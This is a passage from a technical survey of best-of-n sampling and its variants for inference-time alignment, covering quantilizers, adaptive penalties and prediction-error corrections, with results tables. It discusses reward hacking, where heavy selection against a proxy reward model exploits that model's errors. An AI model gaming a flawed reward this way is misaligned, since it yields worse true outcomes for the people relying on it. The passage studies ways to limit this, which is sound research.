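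*Best-of-Poisson* is a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When the reward is a response's rank among the model's possible responses, the method's KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of that of the optimal tilt with the same expected reward. An engineer can therefore try different strengths of the KL penalty by changing the Poisson mean, without retraining the model.

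Soft best-of-n picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring draw. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy reward was made misleading on only the top 5% of scores. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with tuned randomness gave roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the highest score.

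### How the measure of success changes the verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote. They measure success by win rate against the reference policy instead of expected true reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks two responses from the reference policy, because people supply comparisons rather than scores. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

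Win rate limits the value of rare responses. A policy that always gives a response from the top 1% wins 99.5% of comparisons, so finding the best response in a million can add at most half a percentage point, however much better that response is. The earlier argument against best-of-n relied on large differences in reward among rare responses, and these differences barely affect win rate.

| Measure of success | Further condition | Best-of-n with the best n |
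|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | Good average coverage only | Suboptimal |
| Expected true reward | Largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) also small | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Share of correct answers | Good policy is the reference restricted to correct answers | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Win rate against the reference | Few pairs ranked wrongly | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

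Win rate is a suitable measure for a chatbot whose users compare ordinary answers, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. A policy that causes a disaster in one of every thousand responses lowers its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The less favourable result about expected reward is therefore more relevant to safety.

Too many samples still lead to reward hacking under either measure. Sriraman and Block therefore derive a variant that penalises a policy only for the probability it gives a response in excess of M times that response's probability under the reference policy. The exact optimum is the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of responses by proxy reward, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The system approximates this by drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M, and more samples only make the approximation more accurate. They prove that,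 when performance is measured by win rate, the chi-squared method can do worse than this one by any factor. They still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where extra samples need not be safe, because M requires tuning just as n does.

### Adapting to the prompt or the response

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of caution differs between prompts. A high-scoring response may be worth finding when high scores are rare, but when many responses score close to the maximum, picking the highest is more likely to exploit errors in the reward model. (The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, which differs from how Kwa's team uses the term.) For each prompt, the method uses the top scores to estimate how closely responses cluster near the maximum, then chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared. With a penalty halfway between the two, for example,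 the weight on a response grows with the square of a linear function of its reward.

In tests with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-n overoptimized and the chi-squared method stopped improving early, while the adaptive method reached higher true rewards. The theory compares upper bounds on the loss, and the method with the lowest bound may not have the lowest actual loss. Hsu's team describe their rule for choosing the penalty as a heuristic and warn that the estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

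A penalty on the whole distribution treats unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error is larger on unfamiliar ones, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. Their proof that this beats best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting, so the case for the method is mainly experimental. They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, training the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 samples, in percent:

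| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical response worked best. This beat choosing the highest-scoring response even after the correction, apparently because the reward model was so unreliable on those benchmarks.
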